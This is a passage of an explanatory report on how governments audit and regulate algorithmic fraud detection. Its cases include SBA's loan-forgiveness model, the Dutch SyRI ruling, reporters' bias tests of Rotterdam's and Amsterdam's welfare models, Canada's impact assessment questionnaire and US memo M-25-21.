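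The evidence on how the dismissals affected the offices' work is mixed. Trump nominated replacements at several of the agencies, including SBA, in the spring of 2025. The Veterans Affairs office nonetheless went on to publish its critical review of the department's contract figures. The Health and Human Services office froze funding for New York's Medicaid fraud unit, which fit the administration's campaign against New York, though the office gave its own reasons.

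Readers can't tell from published reports which subjects an office chose not to examine. In 2023 Ware published a fraud estimate more than five times his agency's and kept his job. An inspector general who could be fired by email has a reason to hesitate before doing the same.

### Auditing an agency's AI

GAO's 2021 framework for AI accountability groups the practices auditors should look for under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and suggests questions and audit procedures for each. For example, auditors might ask who is responsible for a model or whether its accuracy has slipped since the agency started using it.

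GAO found that SBA's fraud checks also used AI. In November 2020 a contractor began using a machine-learning model on paycheck loans that SBA had already paid and that its new rules had flagged. The contractor trained the model on past reviews to predict which loans SBA would forgive. The contractor then recommended that SBA forgive about 92,000 flagged loans without having a person review them.

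SBA officials said this let them concentrate on riskier loans and reduced false alarms. That is a sensible use of a model when there are millions of flags to review, but a model trained on past reviews also learns the reviewers' mistakes. GAO warned that some of the 92,000 loans could have been fraudulent, and it questioned how the contractor had set the threshold for dropping a flag. It did not estimate how many loans the model got wrong, though investigating a random sample of 400 would have provided an estimate.

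GAO also checked whether SBA had followed a rule requiring agencies to list their uses of AI. SBA had promoted the tool in 2023 as "first of its kind artificial intelligence," yet it reported no AI uses for fiscal 2022 or 2023, and its officials told GAO it had never had any. They said they no longer considered the tool AI, although federal law defines machine learning as a type of AI. An auditor who relied on SBA's list would not have known there was a model to check. Trump has since rescinded the executive order behind the rule.

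Inspectors general have started to examine newer tools. In January 2026, the Veterans Affairs inspector general warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from the AI chatbots its clinicians could use with patient information. The warning did not estimate how often the chatbots were wrong.

### Who checks the inspectors general

Inspectors general also run their own large data analyses. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of 21 inspectors general that Congress set up in 2020, matched loan applications against Social Security records. It found $5.4 billion in potentially fraudulent loans that used questionable Social Security numbers. SBA couldn't have run this check because it had no legal access to the data. A follow-up in May 2023 found $38 million in loans tied to the Social Security numbers of people who had died.

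These analyses compared records, which makes them easier to check than an AI model, but they still only flagged possible fraud. In a 2023 analysis, GAO found signs of fraud for 3.7 million of 13.4 million loan recipients, or 28%, a larger share than Ware's 21%.

Some inspectors general are now helping to find fraud with AI. The inspector general who oversees the IRS is a partner in the National Fraud Detection Center, the Justice Department team that reportedly uses AI. If the center's cases are counted in an official fraud total, that inspector general will have helped produce the number and will be badly placed to audit it.

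Audit offices at federal agencies review one another's work, normally every three years, under CIGIE, the inspectors general's joint council. The reviewers check whether an office follows auditing standards, which is different from rerunning its estimates. GAO can also audit inspectors general, and Congress can question them. The House Committee on Small Business held a hearing on Ware's estimate two weeks after he published it. The hearing record, *Pandemic Fraud Accountability* (2023), reprints SBA's competing report in full.

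## The Netherlands: a court that could not check one fraud model and reporters who tested another

A US inspector general can make an agency hand over its fraud model. In 2020, judges in The Hague had to rule on a Dutch fraud-detection system without seeing its model, because the government kept it secret even from them. Rotterdam later gave reporters the model it had used to score welfare recipients, and Amsterdam let them test one it was still developing. All three systems flagged individual people rather than estimating total fraud, but totals like the invented $585 million start from flags like these.

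### SyRI: seventeen kinds of records and a secret model

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (risk indication system), linked government records to find people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including jobs, fines, property, housing, debts, education and pensions. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI when they wanted to investigate an area together. They started five such projects from 2015 on.

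A foundation working for the government replaced names with codes, linked the files and applied the risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and picked out anyone whose total passed a cut-off. The foundation then restored the names, and analysts at a government inspectorate decided which people to flag in what the law called a "risk report." The report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

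Civil rights groups sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation, FNV, joined them. They argued that SyRI was a dragnet that used deep learning, a form of AI, on ordinary citizens. The government replied that SyRI only compared existing records using a "simple decision tree" and did not predict anyone's behavior.

The Hague District Court (2020), in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, wrote that it was "unable to assess the correctness" of the government's disputed description of SyRI. The state had disclosed neither the model nor its warning signs, and had offered nothing else the court could verify. The state said that people who knew the signs could change their behavior to avoid them. US agencies make the same argument for withholding fraud models.

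### How the judges reached their decision

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to private and family life. A government may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as the country's economic well-being.

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The judges did not decide whether the law behind it was clear enough, because they thought the law failed the necessity test anyway.

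The government won on the first part of that test. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some interference, citing €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. These figures came from the government, whose sources included a 2013 report by the accounting firm PwC. The claimants did not contest them, so the court relied on them untested.

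The government lost because the judges found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. It had cited safeguards that included a closed list of data categories, coded names, deletion deadlines, human analysts and warning signs that the inspectorate had validated. The judges answered that the law gave no information about which facts counted as warning signs, how the model worked or how anyone had validated it. A person with a risk report would struggle to contest it, and someone without one could not find out whether the government had used their records properly.

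The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The judges saw a risk that the model would connect fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. They did not think the analysts' review removed that risk, because how the analysts chose the final cases was secret too.

The judges also objected that no independent party reviewed a project before it began. Each agency decided whether its own data were necessary, but no one had to consider the effect of combining all the files. The government had assessed the law's effect on privacy once, before the current EU privacy rules applied, and had not repeated the assessment for each of the five projects.

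The court declared that the parts of the law governing SyRI had no binding effect, but it left in force a separate section that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. It did not find that SyRI discriminated or that its flags were wrong, and it said that risk profiles can be lawful. It assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

The claimants had also asked for the risk models from two of the projects. The judges refused, saying that the claimants could seek the models through the administrative courts and that the law's illegality did not oblige the state to disclose them. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The lawsuit ended SyRI without producing an estimate of how often its flags had been right.

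### How reporters got Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam stopped using SyRI in 2019, but from 2017 it also ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with its own machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1 by combining 500 decision trees. Each tree was a chain of up to nine questions and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it.

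In an average year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

The city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticized the model in 2021. Its report *Gekleurde technologie* ("Colored technology") found that residents could not see what part the algorithm had played when the city called them in. It also warned that the algorithm could produce biased results by using low literacy as a stand-in for other traits. The city did not check whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. According to answers to parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the city accepted all six recommendations but pointed out that the model estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect fraud. The city paused the model that year.

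Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, had meanwhile been looking for a model to test. It sent more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Only Rotterdam handed over a complete model. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city first released the code it had used to build the model, a list of the variables and its own evaluations. It added the trained model after about a year of negotiation.

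Rotterdam refused to release the model's training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of charts showing how each variable was distributed. When the reporters looked at the page's source code, they found the individual records behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had released the records by accident, reported the mistake to its privacy officer and asked the reporters to delete the data. They decided to keep it until they had published.

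Even with this luck, the public got a full picture of the model only six years after the city began using it, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023). The city had stopped using it almost two years earlier.

### Testing it on constructed profiles

Unlike a chatbot, a trained model like Rotterdam's always gives the same record the same score, so the reporters could change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. They made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. They then counted how many people in each copy passed the threshold for the riskiest 10%. The copies differed only in gender, so any gap in the counts came from how the model used it.

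They did the same with other characteristics, alone and in combination.

| Profile given to everyone in the data | Compared with | Times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | 1.25 |
| Struggles with Dutch | Speaks Dutch well | About 2.2 |
| Mother with money problems | Man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 |

The last two rows show extremes. The reporters built those profiles partly from traits they already knew would raise a score, and some describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as a 65-year-old with a small child. To check that the results didn't depend on the training records, the reporters repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly found the same patterns.

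By changing one fact at a time, the reporters could also see which gaps had other causes. In the real records, parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the reporters gave everyone a single child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the parents' extra risk therefore came from other things they had in common, such as a past relationship.

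Age affected the model's scores more than any other factor, and younger people received higher risk scores. The model learned this pattern from training data that included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have had about 880.

WIRED's story, republished by the Pulitzer Center, concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The tests clearly support this in one sense, because the model gave different scores to people who were identical except for their gender or their skill in Dutch, an imperfect stand-in for ethnicity. The tests don't show that the model was wrong more often about women or migrants. To check that, the reporters needed to know which people in the data had broken the rules, and Rotterdam withheld this. The scores may differ because some groups broke the rules more often, or because investigators looked harder at them in the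 past.

### How accurate was it?

Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. The city had investigated a random sample of recipients and found that about 21% had broken some rule. If "50% better" means that investigations found violations 1.5 times as often, about 32 of every 100 people the model selected had broken a rule and 68 had not.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom the reporters consulted, looked at the model's error curve and called it "essentially random guessing." That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, since finding a hundred extra violations a year is a real gain. But the violations included people who had failed to report a change in their lives, so the share who were deliberately cheating was probably lower than 32%. The city also caused many of these people needless distress.

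Rotterdam largely agreed with the reporters. It told them that its own tests had found bias, that it had changed the model's variables four times before giving up on it, and that language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background. The model's code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the people flagged, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said Rotterdam had opened the model partly to learn from others. The city declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

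### Amsterdam runs the reporters' tests

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to decide which new welfare applications needed investigating, a job caseworkers normally do. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real problems. Smart Check used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, age and nationality. The city also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to particular facts.

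When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for the code and documents in early 2023, the city sent them at once. It could not legally share applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. According to Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, these included the number of right and wrong flags in each group, which Rotterdam had never provided.

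The city had first tested the model on old applications, which staff investigated again without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

The figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how hard it is to say what a fair model would do. The first version flagged 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants therefore ran a greater risk of a needless investigation, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake (40% against 33%).

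Amsterdam chose to even out the first of these, the chance that an applicant would face a needless investigation. Lighthouse pointed out that if groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, closing one of these gaps widens another. The city gave some training cases more weight, and most of the difference between nationalities disappeared.

Then it tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at picking the right ones.

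Lighthouse suspected that the city had set the threshold too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A low threshold might explain the extra flags, but not why the bias reversed.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw told the project's history in an article also available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

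Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, noted that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own tests had found to be biased too, against women and Dutch nationals. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed Smart Check from the start. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify scoring everybody. By 2025 Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

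Letting an agency run outsiders' tests protects privacy, but the outsiders have to trust the results it reports. Lighthouse saw no sign that Amsterdam had changed any numbers, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Some of the new results also differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, but the conclusions stayed the same. Even an agency that has all its own records may be unable to reproduce its figures exactly if it didn't save each step.

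### The national auditors

The Netherlands Court of Audit, an audit office like GAO and not a court of law, began examining government algorithms around the same time. It found that the first ones it examined "were not black boxes" and that auditors could analyze them (*Understanding algorithms*, 2021). This weakens the argument that such systems are too complicated to check, although the finding covers only the algorithms in that audit.

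A year later, the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against a list of basic requirements, and six failed (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The problems included poor control over how an algorithm performed, possible bias and weak protection against data leaks. The minister responsible for digital policy promised to work with the agencies on them.

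The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported in *Focus on AI in central government* (October 2024) that 70 organizations were using or had used 433 AI systems, 167 of them experimental. For more than half of the systems, the organizations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The auditors also found that organizations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. For its audit of 2025, the court selected algorithms used by customs and the police.

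### A public register with gaps

Only 5% of the AI systems in the auditors' 2024 count were on the national Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch authorities describe the algorithms they use.

The register opened in December 2022. It had 675 entries on January 1, 2025, according to a Dutch government letter to parliament, and 1,074 by September 4. Members of parliament complained about slow progress, and ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

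Registration was still voluntary in November 2025, when the digital rights group Bits of Freedom published *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of the ten largest cities. It found 66 register entries for Amsterdam, 18 for Rotterdam, and none for Breda and Nijmegen. Breda had, without a legal basis, used a data dragnet to look for fraud and crime in poor neighborhoods. Rotterdam's audit office had counted at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms in the city, more than three times as many as the city had registered. Even so, the office's second report was much milder than its 2021 report, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

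Bagchi also asked the ten cities for the impact assessments in which they weigh the risks of algorithms that profile people or look for fraud. She got usable documents from four cities, covering 11 algorithms. Only Nijmegen sent documents on time. Rotterdam, which had been open with Lighthouse, ignored the request and a formal warning, then published some documents seven months later without telling her. Tilburg had no documents to send.

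An entry in the register can also be out of date. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page describes Smart Check and correctly marks it "out of use." Amsterdam last edited the page in September 2025, almost two years after ending the pilot, but it still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. Both claims fit the tests the city ran before the pilot, but the pilot's results contradicted them. The page gives the pilot's dates but not its results.

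People selected by an algorithm may find out about it more often than they did under SyRI. In a letter on automated risk selection, the Dutch government (2026) included the condition that people be able to know they were selected if a decision about them follows. That would still leave out anyone a model flags but investigators clear.

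## Impact assessments: Canada's questionnaire and the US rules for high-impact AI

People can learn from the Dutch register that their government uses a fraud model, but Canadian federal departments have to do more. Before a department starts using a system that makes decisions about people, or helps make them, it must fill in a questionnaire about the risks and publish the result, called an algorithmic impact assessment. In 2025 the US government kept a similar requirement to assess its riskiest uses of AI, but agencies don't have to publish the assessments.

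### Canada's 106 questions

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, set the requirement in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered if it contributes at any point to an "administrative decision," one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The system doesn't have to use AI, and it is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent counts as contributing to a decision. A program that only checks whether an applicant is 18 isn't covered, because it involves no judgment.

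The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or what the department does to reduce that risk. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of up to 169 points. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, and their topics include consultation, data quality, audit trails, appeals and privacy.

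A department can take 15% off its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines the department's duties. The table lists the main duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which Canada has since amended.

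| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Final decision by a person | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
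| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The department must publish the expert review, or a summary of it, before launch. At the lowest level, it only has to give a general explanation of common decision results, but at the higher levels it must tell each person it turns down why. Duties at every level include testing for bias, telling people how to challenge a decision, and publishing information on how well the system works.

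### Scoring the invented fraud model

Suppose the invented benefits agency were Canadian and used its model to choose whom to investigate. Its score would depend on its answers to all 65 risk questions, so the scores below are only illustrative.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients | 22 | 13 |
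| System | What it does and who built it | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its results, whether it keeps learning | 15 | 11 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | Rights, income, how easily the agency can undo a decision | 52 | 28 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, quality | 55 | 29 |
| Raw impact score | | 169 | 96 |

A score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the model at Level III. At that level, a person must make the final decision in every case.

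Now suppose the agency promises good safeguards and earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just above the 80% mark. Its score drops by 15%, to 81.6 points, or 48%. That puts the model at Level II, where the agency could cut off benefits without anyone reading the file. With 61 mitigation points, the model would stay at Level III, and an official would have to look at the case of each of the 49,500 honest people it wrongly flags.

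A department can also get a lower score by not knowing the answer to a question, because the instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. An agency that bought its model from a vendor and couldn't answer risk questions worth 12 points would score 84 instead of 96. That would also put it at Level II, even if it had no safeguards.

The score reflects how much harm a system could do and what procedures surround it. According to the official description, it accounts for measures to ensure accuracy but not for a measured error rate, so a precision of 15.4% would not by itself raise the score. Departments could disclose that figure later, because the directive requires them to publish information on effectiveness, but it does not require them to investigate a random sample of flags.

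### How the Canadian system works in practice

Canada places few requirements on tools that score low on its impact assessment. One example is a tool for managing work on claims for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, it had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I. No outside expert had to review it, and the department did not have to notify claimants. Claimants can still read a 20-page account of the tool, which is more than Americans can read about most of the systems behind the Fraud Ledger.

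The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reports that the questionnaire and its scoring have changed several times and that the officials in charge call it a work in progress. Scores from different years therefore aren't strictly comparable.

Some of the systems most like a fraud model are exempt from the process. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays family benefits, is exempt because of the law that created it. National security systems are also exempt, as are systems that predate April 2020, unless a department has significantly changed them.

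The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, also listed the directive's scope, peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The public can't object to a system before launch if the assessment comes out afterward. Under the 2023 version of the directive, departments must publish the assessment before launch and update it on a schedule.

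The main weakness of Canada's questionnaire is that the department that wants the system also answers the questions. Expert review is a partial check, but it applies only from Level II up, and the department's answers determine the level.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

Vought (2025), the White House budget director, set out the current US rules in memo M-25-21 to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on a person's or organization's access to credit, employment or government services. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as detecting fraud in government services.

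An agency has to test a high-impact system under realistic conditions before using it. If it can't see inside a commercial model, it must question the model and study the answers, or send test cases to the vendor. It must then write an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency works now
- the data, and whether they suit the purpose
- possible effects on privacy and civil rights
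- the costs, and when the agency will reassess the system
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help to build it
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who use it, and give the people it affects a human review and a chance to appeal. The agency had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memo, to document all this or stop using the system.

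These duties would have applied to DOGE's review of the humanities grants with ChatGPT if the review had happened a year later, because DOGE used ChatGPT's answers as grounds for ending grants. Vought signed the memo on the last of the three days when DOGE ended the grants.

The memo lets agencies avoid its requirements for high-impact AI in several ways. An agency can decide that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't high-impact, provided an official explains the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must publish summaries of both kinds of decision. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

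The words "principal basis" give agencies the most room to avoid the high-impact category, because an agency can argue that staff make the decisions and the AI only informs them. The memo partly blocks this argument, since a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But under the same memo, an AI tool can be one step in a fraud process without being the principal basis for the outcome. In August 2026 the federal personnel office told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). Vought's list, however, includes pre-employment screening and hiring.

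The argument that staff make the decisions gets weaker as staff leave. In October, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

Nobody outside government can enforce any of this directly. A footnote states that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public.

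### What agencies had done by the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April deadline and compared their answers with their published lists of AI uses. The results varied widely. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the risk information for 90 high-impact systems, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to development or retired them, which exempted them from the rules. The Labor Department said it had paused or dropped every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its list showed that nobody had finished an independent review.

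Other agencies changed how they classified their tools. The Energy Department, for example, removed the high-impact label from two deployed tools, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. That may have been right, since an office assistant rarely makes decisions about people's rights, but it also ended the duty to test them. The department was also one of the few with a waiver in use, though the waiver covered a document search tool that it didn't classify as high-impact.

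Five departments had neither posted an updated list nor answered. They included Justice and Health and Human Services (HHS), two of the main agencies behind the administration's fraud figures. Six weeks later HHS announced its ChatGPT review of states' audits.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024, because much of the memo repeats one from the Biden administration. He therefore had little sympathy for agencies that were still struggling. The Department of Homeland Security, one of the five, had the excuse of a partial government shutdown.

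In September the inspector general who oversees the IRS found that the agency kept inconsistent records of data-quality checks on its high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that in some cases the IRS had not yet assessed the risks.

### What the public inventories leave out

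The lists that FedScoop compared are AI use case inventories, which most agencies must publish every year. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), the White House budget office (OMB) asks agencies for each system's purpose, outputs, developer and the data used to train or test it. For a high-impact system in full use, OMB also asks whether the agency has tested it, assessed its impact and had it independently reviewed. Agencies answer these questions from a list of options and don't have to attach the test results or the assessment, so an outsider learns that a test took place but not, for example, that 15% of the flags were right.

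The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses, and national security systems and most research are also exempt. Agencies can also withhold anything that a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exemption would protect, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide inefficiency.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS. More than half of them, 65, were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The remaining 61 match the number that FedScoop found for the IRS in the Treasury Department's public inventory. GAO noted that even the internal list didn't include all the ways the IRS was using AI.

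An agency's inventory can list common office uses of AI, such as summarizing a long report, writing code, and turning data into charts, as a single entry. Staff might use the same steps to produce an official claim. If an analyst asked a chatbot to write the code that counts Medicaid patients, and the code mistakenly added up monthly totals, the inventory might show only that the agency generates code with AI.

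### A fraud tool missing from the list

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which reported the largest "uncovered" total on the Fraud Ledger, published its first inventory in March 2026. In a separate May report also called *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO wrote that SBA could not explain why it had published none before. Officials cited missing documentation and turnover among responsible staff. SBA had paused its AI use in March 2025, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. One pilot tested whether AI could report fraud in SBA's program data, according to FedScoop.

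In January 2026 SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot. In July it announced it was expanding the work, with software that would flag anomalies in pandemic loans and produce leads for investigators (SBA, 2026). In the same news release, SBA said it had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers in five states, tied to over $10 billion in suspected fraud. A suspended borrower can't get another small business or disaster loan from SBA.

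The release doesn't state that Palantir's software picked the borrowers or produced the $10 billion, and SBA may have done both without it. The inventory should have helped settle this, but FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that SBA's inspector general found the pilot wasn't in it. Although the model could flag loans as fraudulent, SBA managers told the inspector general's staff that the pilot wasn't high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed.

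The inspector general has the better argument, at least if SBA acts on the flags. Vought's list includes both fraud detection and loan decisions. The exemption for pilots might have covered the early work, but it doesn't remove the duty to list a pilot. It is also hard to apply to a project that SBA describes as entering a new phase. SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for identifying high-impact uses.

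### Do the rules cover a total that names nobody?

These rules all apply to decisions that affect people. Publishing a fraud total on a website doesn't cut off anyone's benefits, so an agency could run a model over a million records, announce $585 million in fraud and claim that it didn't need an impact assessment.

The Canadian text largely supports that reading. The guide lists research and program evaluation among the activities outside the directive, because they don't affect anyone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It encourages voluntary compliance for AI that supports policy decisions. It also describes clients as individuals or businesses, so a federal claim about a province's health spending would probably fall outside the directive too.

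The US memo leaves slightly more room because its definition of high-impact AI covers actions with a significant effect on an "entity's" access to critical government resources. If the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) relied mainly on an AI analysis to withhold $1 billion from a state, someone could argue that the analysis was high-impact. A figure in a speech or press release is much harder to fit into the definition. The memo's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, such as the automated rules that flagged 6.7 million pandemic loan applications. Canada's directive would cover rules like those if they involved judgment.

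The inventory duty is broader because it also covers AI that affects no one's rights. A model that produced only a total should therefore appear in a US inventory, unless it is exempt or the agency grouped it into a collective entry.

European rules have the same gap. The European Union's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems, including those that evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or help an agency reclaim those benefits. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems to December 2027 at the latest. The United Kingdom has no general assessment duty of this kind. Since 2024, government policy, though not law, has required central departments to publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions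 with a public effect or deal directly with the public.

| Rule | Model that flags people for investigation | Model that produces only a public total |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Covered | Probably not covered |
| US high-impact rules | Covered if the flags are a principal basis for action | Probably not covered |
| US inventories | Listed, unless exempt or withheld | Should be listed, perhaps only collectively |
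| EU rights assessment | Covered if it evaluates people's right to benefits | Not covered |
| UK transparency records | Covered if it significantly influences decisions | Covered only if the total significantly influences a decision |

In practice, an agency seldom stops at announcing a total. The invented agency's $585 million figure rests on a list of 58,500 people, and someone will eventually want to investigate them. The rules apply at that point, but the agency may have announced the figure months earlier, before anyone had to test the model.

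### What an assessment leaves for an auditor

The best argument for impact assessments is that they create documents. FOIA reaches only records that exist, and in August 2026 the National Archives advised agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Agencies would find it much harder to treat a required assessment as disposable than a chatbot conversation. An inspector general, a court or a records requester could demand the assessment, which would have been written before anyone had a headline figure to defend.

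In the humanities grants case, establishing who had written the prompt and who had made the decisions took a court order and sworn testimony. A completed assessment under Vought's memo would have described the tool and its data, reported how it performed in testing, and been signed by whoever accepted the risk. Whoever completed it would also have had to define "DEI" or leave the definition visibly missing.

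Canada's version has two further advantages for an auditor. A department completes the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, so an auditor with both copies can see what changed. If the software belongs to a vendor, the directive requires the government to keep the right to test it, or have outside experts test it, for an audit, investigation or court case. Houston's school district had no such access to the formula it used to rate its teachers.

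An assessment can still be wrong or out of date, and officials who want a system have a motive to write a flattering one. But an auditor can test whether the statements in a signed document are true. The IRS's inspector general could report inconsistencies in the records of data checks because there were some records to compare. At SBA, the inventories were missing, and officials could not tell GAO what had happened.

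## Reproducibility rules: the MAHA report and the US Information Quality Act

Governments have rules for what they publish as well as impact assessments for the tools they use, but the publishing rules did not stop a White House report from citing studies that don't exist. The "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report, released on May 22, 2025, blamed chronic illness in American children on factors including poor nutrition, environmental toxins and screen time. It came from a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who promised "gold-standard" science. At least seven of the report's 522 footnotes cited sources that nobody could find.

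### Checking the footnotes one by one

According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*, Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto of the news site NOTUS spent five days going through the MAHA report's citations. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* describes their method. They looked up the journal issue in each suspicious citation and read its table of contents. They also searched for the exact titles, and for one paper, on steroids for children with asthma, the only result was the MAHA report. When they wrote to the supposed authors, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes replied that she had not written the paper on teenage anxiety that the report cited with her as first author.

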